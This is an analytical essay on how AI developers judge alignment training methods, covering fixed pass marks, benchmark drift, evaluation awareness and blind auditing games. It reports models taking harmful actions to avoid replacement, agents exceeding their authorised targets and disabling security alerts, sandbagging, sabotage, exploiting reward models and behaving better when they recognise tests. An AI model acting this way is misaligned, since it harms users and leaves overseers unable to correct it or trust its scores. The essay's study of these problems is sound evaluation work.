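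Anthropic researchers developed a variant called model spec midtraining (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*). A model spec describes how a company wants its model to behave. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a spec and the reasons for it, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Their test put a model in charge of a company's email, let it discover that the company might replace it, and gave it a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

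A better comparison is with the strongest alternative, fine-tuning on examples that included the model's reasoning, which alone reached 48% and 14%. Li and colleagues used four training seeds for these results, so luck is a less likely explanation than in the pretraining study. But when they increased the amount of fine-tuning data, the alternative caught up on one of the two models, and both methods came close to zero. The value of the extra stage therefore depends on how much fine-tuning data a team has. The post announcing the method gives no capability results, so a team could not yet check it against a non-inferiority margin.

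The third study, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), directly tested whether the pretraining result carries over to a more realistic setting. It used three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

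On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On seven chat evaluations, training on either kind of document left the model at least as well behaved as the baseline, and the two kinds gave mostly similar results. On evaluations where the model acts as an agent, the three models' averages didn't differ significantly.

The model trained on bad examples was a useful control because the bad documents improved the chat results about as much as the good ones did. Without it, the chat results would have looked like a success. The content of the stories probably mattered less than the fact that they were about AI behaviour. OpenAI concluded that this kind of midtraining did not meaningfully improve the model, but it remained interested in other versions.

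The company reports no significant differences in capability on GPQA Diamond or a set of programming problems. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a single pass could easily miss a five-point loss.

The same documents would have met a rule based on short scenarios but not one based on agent tasks. Changing the threshold would have mattered much less than changing the test, so a team writing such a rule should probably spend more time choosing the deciding test than choosing between a four-point and a five-point improvement.

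Researchers on another OpenAI project instead judged their method by how many benchmarks improved. They mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness into reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. A useless method would improve about half, so the count is impressive even if many of the benchmarks overlap. But the count gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one, and a serious decline on one of the other nine benchmarks would hardly change it.

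### How OpenAI describes its own decisions

In recent statements about how it trains and deploys models, OpenAI describes several conditions for going ahead but gives few numbers.

On 29 September 2026, the company published guidance on reinforcement learning after a series of security incidents involving its agents. According to The Indian Express, it recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set specific thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. The newspaper gives no values for these thresholds. The guidance does not apply to deployment.

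It also calls safety cases an aspiration. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can contain thresholds, but someone still has to judge whether the whole argument holds.

A month earlier, OpenAI had faced such a decision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its largest planned reinforcement learning run would wait until the company could "establish more evidence of alignment". Almost any favourable result would count as more evidence, so the condition did little to limit what OpenAI could decide later.

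OpenAI was far more exact about monitoring. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The rule sets a time limit and a default action, but staff must still interpret the alert.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. In December, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about training and deployment rest on much more than fixed test scores, including observations from real work, controlled experiments and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, signs of misalignment help it decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

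According to the December statement, models that did better on one of OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in production, even though the rates of good behaviour differed between the two settings. If this holds more widely, a fixed test can help a team choose between methods even when its scores don't show how often a model will behave well in production.

### Judgement and written conditions

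The main argument for judgement is that a rule can only use the measurements people thought of when they wrote it. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. If the deception team's new method passed every test but the model then did something like this in a trial, it would be foolish to adopt the method merely because the rule didn't cover that behaviour.

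Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to measure as a rate. One credible case of a model hiding evidence from its developers may matter more than a four-point change on a benchmark, and there is no obvious way to put the two on a single scale. Fixed tests also become less informative as models learn to recognise them and developers tune their methods to pass them.

These are good arguments against letting a formula make the whole decision, but much weaker ones for leaving everything open until the results arrive. A committee that sees a score of 48 next to one of 22 will be tempted to decide that a few more refusals don't matter. It may be right, but it should have decided beforehand how many more refusals it would accept for a given gain in safety.

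A team can fix in advance what evidence it will examine and who will decide, and still use judgement in weighing that evidence. For example, Marin's gates usually settle whether a change enters the recipe, but the team can object on other grounds.

OpenAI has agreed to have Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for hidden misbehaviour, assess four claims written beforehand, according to Zvi's November 2026 commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The claims contain no numbers, so Apollo's staff must use judgement, but they can't replace a claim that fails with an easier one without readers noticing.

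The deception team could sensibly require anyone who overrides the rule to cite evidence the rule didn't cover. A newly discovered kind of misbehaviour would qualify, but a new argument that a two-point loss of capability is acceptable would not, because the team had already set its margin at one point. The requirement should apply to rejecting a method as well as to adopting one.

### Which studies fixed a pass mark?

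As of December 2026, none of the Anthropic and OpenAI publications discussed here states how much improvement would lead the company to adopt an alignment method, or how little would lead it to drop one. It is unconfirmed whether any frontier laboratory has published such numbers elsewhere, for example in Google DeepMind's policies or in the system cards that companies issue with new models. The 2025 survey *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a Google DeepMind policy under which the company's safety councils review a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold, but that threshold doesn't determine which training method to use.

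| Method | Measures and result | Capability cost | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-designed methods for single failures (Chen and colleagues) | Three to five benchmarks, a held-out benchmark and Petri; 26% to 96% of headroom closed | IFEval down for all ten winners, by up to 12 points | Loose limit on capability loss fixed beforehand; no minimum improvement |
| Agent-designed methods for ten failures at once, 32-billion-parameter model (Chen and colleagues) | Petri; winning score 21.61 | Slightly more refusals, 1.047 against 1.011 | Limits on side effects fixed beforehand; no minimum improvement |
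| Training data written by Claude Sonnet 5 for an early Opus 4.8 (Chen and colleagues) | Petri; 65% of the gap closed, against 72% for the released model | No figure given | Limits on side effects; no minimum improvement |
| Alignment pretraining (Tice and colleagues) | Choices in short scenarios; bad choices down from 45% to 9% | About 2 to 4.6 points on average | None stated beforehand; cost judged acceptable afterwards |
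| Model spec midtraining (Li and colleagues) | Harmful actions by email agents; down from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% | No figure in the announcement | Never stated |
| Midtraining on stories about AI (OpenAI) | Scenario, chat and agent tests; no consistent benefit beyond the scenarios | No significant difference on two benchmarks | Never stated |
| Beneficial-trait training (The Decoder) | 44 of 53 benchmarks improved | No figure reported | None reported |
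| OpenAI's guidance for reinforcement learning (The Indian Express) | Whether models recognise tests, among other signs | Not applicable | Blocking thresholds recommended; no values reported |

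## What happens to a threshold when the benchmark changes?

A threshold only works if a score means the same thing when the team applies the rule as it did when they wrote it. Months can pass in between, and in that time people may correct the benchmark's questions, update its grader or replace its software. The models being tested change too. Any of these changes can cause benchmark drift, which makes a sensible threshold too easy or too hard to meet even though the rule hasn't changed.

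Suppose a team wants its model to follow instructions more reliably. The baseline passes 80% of the test cases, as graded by another language model. The team wants a gain of five points, so it registers the rule "adopt at 85%". Before the team tests its new method, the grader's provider releases a more lenient version. The baseline would now score 83%, but nobody reruns it. The new method scores 86%, and the team adopts it even though the gain is only three points. If a stricter grader had instead lowered the baseline to 77%, a method with the full five-point gain would have scored 82% and been rejected.

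Rerunning the baseline would have prevented both mistakes, but it doesn't protect against every kind of drift. Most of the documented cases come from capability benchmarks. Much of this evidence also applies to safety tests, because their items, graders and software can go wrong too. Safety tests are more likely than capability benchmarks to be affected by models recognising the test and by changes in what counts as harm.

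### Faulty items and their correction

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models rank similarly on the new version but all score higher. The update would therefore have made a fixed threshold easier to meet, though it probably wouldn't have changed which of two methods scored better.

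Some thresholds on the old version may have been impossible to meet. Its hardest tier had 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62%. Faulty problems also shrink the differences between methods. If every answer to a fifth of the problems is marked wrong, a method that helps a model solve five more problems per hundred will typically raise its score by only four points.

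How much work a correction takes depends on where the error was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two repairs from January 2026. One fixed an error in the grader, so Epoch could regrade the answers it had kept. The other fixed the wording of a problem, so models had to answer again, and Epoch reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier. This saved computing, but only those models could gain from the repair. The effect was small because one problem is worth about two points, but a team comparing two methods should still rerun both.

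OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description didn't mention.

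The share of problems with faulty tests is probably lower across the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found difficult. But 59.4% of the 138 it chose is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed those and solved everything else would score about 84%. Under an "adopt at 85%" rule, a method could pass only if its model guessed what some of the faulty tests required or had seen the answers.

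### Leaked items and scores near the maximum

Models had seen some of the benchmark's answers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't include, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some problems.

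If test items leak into training data, scores can rise from one generation of models to the next even though the benchmark hasn't changed. Two fine-tuning methods that start from the same pretrained model will often benefit about equally from the leak, so the comparison between them may still be fair unless one method also trains on the test items. A leaked safety test may also teach the model what such tests look like.

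Moving to a newer benchmark doesn't reliably solve these problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and within eight months the best pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were so weak that incomplete solutions passed, so the faults could raise scores as well as lower them.

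High scores cause a different problem, because no method can gain five points over a baseline of 97%. On a safety test the limit is usually zero failures, and a model may already have reached it. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The same test can't show whether another method would make Astra any safer. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the behaviour never happens, since zero failures in 100 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

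When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it explained that it keeps making its safety evaluations harder and replaces any that models pass perfectly. This keeps the tests useful, but a threshold set for an old test has no clear meaning on its replacement. OpenAI also warned against reading scores on deliberately difficult tests as real-world rates of misbehaviour.

### Changed formulas and test software

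A score can change even if the items and the model's answers stay the same. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting program had also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow and tended to lower the time horizon estimates for weak models and raise those for strong ones. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

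METR also found that a better model can get a lower score. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the fitted curve became steeper and the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five, almost doubled. A team with a threshold on the 50% figure could therefore reject a method because it made the model more reliable on easy tasks. The fit is sensitive to such changes partly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the strongest models.

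The software that runs a test can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses, programs that connect a model to the games and manage its memory. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

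| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard-harness score of 7.8%. That gap is 92 points, compared with 55 when both models use the standard harness.

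A team that takes its baseline's score from a company's announcement could easily make the same mistake. The published figure may also change. According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publishing its launch post. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness makes a benchmark drift because the models change. A scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. In an earlier post, OpenAI reported that during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, its models had begun to reason more about how a task is graded or supervised, which it calls "metagaming".

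*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports evaluation awareness rates of 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when this awareness was removed and rarer when it was added. A safety score can therefore improve simply because models have become better at spotting tests.

OpenAI's December 2026 post reports the opposite result from a recent study, in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, and its experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is for partly explains the gap. A model might, for instance, treat a warning in a test as an obstacle to get past. Evaluation awareness can thus make a model look better or worse than it is, so a team can't correct for it by subtracting a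 few points.

Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production, though OpenAI gives no figures. This tendency across models doesn't guarantee that the better-scoring of two methods will lead to better behaviour in production, especially if one of them changes how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

More realistic tests may help. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, and compares the results with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* examined 13 categories of behaviour in which rates had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while a set of deliberately challenging prompts did so in 7, about as often as chance would. Thirteen categories is a small sample, but a team choosing between two methods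 most needs to know the direction. For tasks that use tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can still show the model that it is being tested.

### Changes in the meaning of harm

A safety test can also become outdated when the world changes. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks their developers had defined beforehand. People can find new ways to misuse a model without its score on such a benchmark changing.

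The same score can also correspond to a different amount of harm. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common harmful requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content on one benchmark, and such requests made up 0.14% of requests in a collection of real conversations. This gives about 7 unrefused requests for hateful or toxic content per 100,000 requests. If requests for such content became three times as common, the figure would rise to about 21, but the benchmark score would stay at 95.1%.

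Few people seem to be watching for these changes. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and their subjects included mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviewees knew that harms change. One had noticed a wave of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, and another described trying to catch up with online communities that keep finding ways around safeguards. But they worried more about leaked test items, scores near the maximum and model developers optimising for the test.

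Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He considers a prompt valid only until he shares it, so he estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. They lacked the time, the money or new data, and one had lost motivation because he couldn't tell whether anyone used his benchmark. The interviewers asked who decides on updates, but the paper reports no answers.

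Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, can't represent the whole field. Still, a team that uses a public safety benchmark shouldn't count on the benchmark's developers to notice drift. The industry participants relied on internal tests for their own products, and one described these tests as constantly adapting. Such changes keep a test relevant, but a threshold set in the spring may apply to a noticeably different test by the autumn.

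### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to freeze everything that affects the score, including the items, the grader, the software and its settings. This would have prevented the grader change in the opening example. But a frozen test keeps its faults, its items continue to leak, and newer models may recognise it more easily. A team also can't freeze a model that another company runs. When METR revised its task set, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A grader could also become unavailable, which the team could avoid by running an open model on its own machines, though it may be a weaker grader.

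The test can change if the team reruns the baseline alongside the new method and uses the same version for both. Rerunning costs much less than training, but it can still be expensive. Each of the Astra runs in the table cost ARC Prize between about $17,000 and $50,000. The team can save money by keeping every answer, so that if only the grader changes, it can regrade those answers instead of rerunning the models.

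The rule should also state its threshold as a difference. In the opening example, "adopt if the new method beats the baseline by at least five points on the same version" would have given the right decision, because 86% is only three points above 83%. The difference still has to be large enough to distinguish from noise, and a five-point gain becomes impossible once the baseline passes 95%. The team could instead require the method to close a set share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, as Chen and colleagues did when they scored alignment methods. The original target was to close a quarter of that gap (5 of 20 points), but the new method closed only 18% (3 of 17).

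Items that appear in both versions of a benchmark help a team tell whether a score rose because the model improved or because the test got easier. Epoch's update to FrontierMath left about 203 problems unchanged, so scores on those problems alone are comparable across the versions. Using 203 problems instead of 338 makes the standard error about 29% larger. Old items have also had the most time to leak, so an improvement on them alone deserves some suspicion.

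An expiry date makes the team check whether a threshold still makes sense. The threshold could expire after a fixed period, such as six months, or after an event, such as a new grader or a baseline score above 95%. Events are usually better because benchmarks don't drift on a regular schedule. Either kind of expiry takes work and gives people who dislike a threshold a chance to argue for an easier one.

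To limit such arguments, the team can register how it will amend the rule:

1. Record what changed in the benchmark, and when.
2. Run the baseline on the old and new versions, keeping the new method's results hidden.
3. Calculate the new threshold from the baseline and the gain originally intended.
4. Publish the amendment with its date, then test the new method.

In the example, the team would raise its threshold to 88%, and the method with 86% would fail. The order of the steps matters because someone who already knows the method scored 86% will find reasons to leave the threshold at 85%. Teams often have time to follow the steps in order. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version came out a month later. A team that used FrontierMath could have suspended its threshold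 in May and registered how it would set a new one before any corrected scores existed.

### When rerunning the baseline fails

Rerunning the baseline assumes that a change in the test affects both methods by about the same amount. The team can check this if it still has both versions of the test:

difference in shift = (new method's score after − before) − (baseline's score after − before)

Suppose the new method in the example had scored 85% with the old grader. The difference in shift is then (86 − 85) − (83 − 80) = −2 points. The gain is the full five points with the old grader but three with the new one, and more baseline runs would not show which is right. Perhaps the new method produces longer answers, and the old grader scored long answers too highly. People would have to read the answers on which the graders disagree, preferably without knowing which method produced them. A small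 difference in shift may be noise, because it combines four measurements.

The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 show how large the difference can be. On the standard harness, Astra scores 45 points higher with maximum reasoning effort than with low effort. On the Provider Adapter, the gain is 0.6 points. If low effort were the baseline and maximum effort a new training method, a team that required a five-point gain would adopt the method on the standard harness and reject it on the Provider Adapter, even if it reran the baseline on each.

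Other models gain different amounts from similar software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. That makes sense for a team that will release its model with those settings, but the team should register the choice before it sees both sets of scores.

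A new selection of tasks can have the same effect. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and measured some older models again. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the ratio between them grew from 16 to 59. The estimates are uncertain and METR had also changed its software, but it attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation. The gap between two versions of one model would probably change much less. The comparison would still depend on which tasks the team considers representative, and rerunning both models can't determine which tasks those should be.

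Evaluation awareness is the hardest case because one of the methods may itself cause the change. The deception team's baseline deceives in 12% of test cases. Suppose that it deceives in 12.5% of the cases it takes for real and 2.5% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 5% of them:

0.95 × 12.5% + 0.05 × 2.5% = 12%

Now suppose the new method leaves both rates of deception unchanged but teaches the model to recognise half of the cases:

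0.5 × 12.5% + 0.5 × 2.5% = 7.5%

Measured deception falls by 4.5 points, more than the four-point drop the team wanted, but users would see no improvement. Both models took the same test on the same day, so rerunning the baseline would only confirm the result.

The team could ask for evidence that test recognition hasn't increased by more than a margin fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues used a similar condition when they rejected training data that made an early Claude model more likely to recognise tests. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so the measured rate may be too low. The team should also compare the two methods on cases taken from real use, which contain fewer signs of a test.

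## Who can be kept from knowing what, and does it help?

A team can set its threshold in advance, rerun its baseline and still choose the wrong method, because testing a model involves many small decisions, such as how hard to probe it, whether to repeat a run that crashed and how to grade an evasive answer. If the testers know which model received the new method, they may make these decisions in ways that favour the result they expect. Blinding hides which model it was until they have made them all.

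### Four kinds of blinding

Developers are blind to the final test if they see neither its items nor its scores while they can still change the method. This prevents adaptive overfitting, but only until someone uses the scores to decide which methods to pursue, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmark. Blinding is also weak if the test is predictable. A developer who knows that most deception tests use a few published scenarios can write similar training examples without seeing any of the test's items.

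Evaluators run the tests and decide what to try next. If they don't know which model had the new method, they are more likely to put the same effort into every model. An evaluator who hopes the method works might stop after a few honest answers from the new model but keep pressing the baseline until it lies. Evaluators can sometimes identify the new model anyway, from a file name, a date or the speed of its replies. They may also recognise it by its behaviour, for instance if it refuses far more requests than the baseline.

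Graders read and judge each answer. Suppose the deception test has 1,000 cases and 60 of each model's answers are borderline. A grader who expects the new method to work might count 20 of its borderline answers as deceptive but 40 of the baseline's. That difference alone would look like a fall in deception of two percentage points, half of what the team wants.

Removing the labels from the answers prevents this only if graders can't identify the method from the answers. If the new method trains on examples that begin "To be upfront", a grader will recognise its answers after reading a few. A language model grader has the same weakness, since it may reward a candid tone even when the content is misleading. The team could have another model rewrite all the answers in one style, but the rewriting might remove or add deception. A safer remedy is to mix in answers from a model fine-tuned on the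 same style with unrelated content, so that the style no longer identifies the method.

The analysts who turn the grades into a verdict are blind if they see the two groups only as A and B until they have fixed the analysis. Blinding them matters most for decisions that the registered plan didn't foresee, and for mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research by Brodeur and colleagues that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, in fields that require researchers to share their data and code. An analyst who knows the labels will probably look harder for bugs when the new method loses, so the bugs that remain will tend to favour the new method.

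Analysts may also guess which group is which. Everyone on the deception team knows that the baseline deceives in 12% of cases, so a group that scores 12% is easy to identify. The analyst can avoid this by writing and testing the analysis program on data with shuffled group labels, where any difference between the groups is due to chance.

### Three blind audits

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains models and plants a problem in at least one of them. Another group investigates the models without knowing how the first group trained them.

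Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams tried to uncover a single model's hidden objective. Its trainers had taught it to write whatever it believed would get a high score from a reward model, a program that rates answers during training. They had also taught it 52 fictional errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting these errors and list them.

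Three of the four teams had access to a sample of the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed. One researcher on the best team found the documents about the errors within 90 minutes.

The successful teams' key discovery was a small set of documents in the training data, which supports the idea that access to that data made the difference. But a comparison of four teams is weak evidence. If exactly one team had failed by chance, it would have been the team without data one time in four. Anthropic also notes that real training data may not contain a few documents that explain everything, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

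The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game with partners. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave three or four auditors five models. Two were sandbagging (concealing what they could do) on at least one test, and the other three were harmless decoys. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each decoy was. They also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee found clear.

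The blinding rules barred the auditors from seeing the training data, trying to work out which original model each suspect came from, or comparing the suspects' scores with one another. Anyone who learned something by accident had to disclose it. The researchers had run a trial game beforehand, partly to look for gaps in the blinding.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. They classified one of the five models correctly, and the only model they were willing to see deployed was one of the sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers to see whether their scores jumped. They classified two correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so this result is no better than guessing,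 though it isn't clear evidence of doing worse.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They used three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two ordinary ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five correctly, which he would have had about a 3% chance of doing by guessing at random.

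The two sets of results differ so much largely because the tasks differed. The sandbagging models' trainers were trying to defeat the auditors, while the sabotaging models' trainers did not try to hide the sabotage. The Anthropic audit's success is therefore evidence only about flagrant misbehaviour, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge.

### What decoys measure

An auditor who accuses every model will catch every saboteur, so a set without harmless models can't distinguish that auditor from a good one. Including harmless models as decoys makes it possible to count false alarms, which changes the conclusions considerably in the sandbagging game.

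| Exercise | Models with a problem | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective (Anthropic) | One model, explained by three of four teams | No harmless models in the game |
| Sandbagging, first phase (Taylor and colleagues) | 1 of 2 caught | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, second phase (Taylor and colleagues) | 1 of 2 caught | 2 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage (Treutlein and colleagues) | 3 of 3 caught | 0 of 2 |

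The auditors' score in the sandbagging game rose from one to two because they correctly judged that a decoy was not sandbagging. They caught a different sandbagger in each phase. Once they could train the models, their confidence that the one they caught in the first phase was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. They had run out of time to try training on the one test where it was sandbagging.

Their stated probabilities can also be scored. The Brier score is the average of

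(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a sandbagger and 0 for a decoy, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The auditors' overall probabilities give 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, so both sets were less accurate than a shrug. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated, because only a probability of 90% or more for each sandbagger could win the game. Scoring auditors by the Brier score instead would remove that incentive, since they get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

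A decoy must be hard to tell from the real thing. Two of the decoys in the sandbagging game had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, and one sandbagger had the same oddity as a decoy. An auditor therefore couldn't win just by noticing that someone had altered a model.

The sabotage audit shows that the choice of decoys can change how well an automated auditor appears to perform. The two ordinary models used as decoys generally misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, so only one of the three saboteurs stood out from them in the auditor's summary and average scores. The researcher found the other two by reading the individual conversations with the most worrying scores. If the decoys had behaved as well as the commercial models, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs.

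A few decoys can't establish that an auditor's rate of false alarms is low. If an auditor raises no false alarms on two decoys, the true rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 10%, the auditor would have to review 29 decoys with no false alarms.

### From testing auditors to testing a training method

All three exercises test auditing methods by measuring how well people and tools find a planted problem. None compares two ways of training a model to be honest. The same design could do so if auditors received models labeled only by code, some trained with the new method and some with the baseline, and ranked them by how much they deceive before learning which were which.

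If auditors rank four models of each kind by honesty, all four from the new method would come out on top by luck 1.4% of the time. With three of each, it would happen 5% of the time. The test depends only on the order of the auditors' scores, which suits an open-ended investigation.

An auditing game tests the auditors, since the organisers already know the right answer. Auditors can also be used to test a training method, but they must already be reliable, because nobody knows how much the new models deceive. The team can check their reliability by including a model it knows to be deceptive. If the auditors don't rank that model near the bottom for honesty, the team shouldn't rely much on their rankings of the others. The team should also include models fine-tuned on unrelated examples, to check whether the auditors are reacting to any sign of extra training.

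The sandbagging game offers some indirect evidence on whether blinding auditors is worthwhile. After it ended, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging and tried several more techniques, some of which looked promising. Taylor and colleagues don't count this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won. Unlike a blind investigator, one who knows which models are sandbagging can keep adjusting a technique until it gives the right answer. However, none of the three exercises ran the same audit both blind and unblinded, so they can't show how large this bias is.

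Blind audits are also hard to repeat. Once auditors know the answers, they can't audit the same models again, so each new estimate needs new people or new models. A team should first run tests that take fewer resources and save blind audits for the methods that pass.

### Test tasks that nobody could tune for

Developers can be blind to part of a test even when the rest is public, as in AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of AlgoPerf's first competition, in which ten teams entered 18 algorithms. The organisers used the same hardware to measure how long each algorithm took to reach a target score on each of eight tasks, such as recognising speech or predicting the properties of molecules.

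Contestants knew the eight tasks. For six of them, the organisers also ran a variant that contestants couldn't tune for, with a small change to the model such as a different activation function (the operation that shapes each artificial neuron's output). *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the contest, describes these randomised variants as a way to simulate new problems. An algorithm earned no points for doing well on a variant, but it lost its score on the original task if it failed on the variant or trained it too slowly.

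This rule removed seven scores in the part of the contest where each algorithm could try five settings. Five of the seven were on the molecule task, and one of those belonged to the organisers' own baseline. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, passed easily, using 18% of the time allowed on the original molecule task and 19% on the variant. It was about 28% faster than the baseline on average across the eight original tasks.

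The five algorithms reached the target on the molecule variant, but they lost their scores because they took more than four times as long as the fastest entry, which used 12% of the time allowed. The contest's winner was the next fastest, at 19%. Without the fastest entry, the limit would have been about 76% of the time allowed, and all five would probably have passed. A contest may need to compare entrants with one another, but a team choosing a method should set its limit relative to its own baseline, so that an unrelated method can't change the result.

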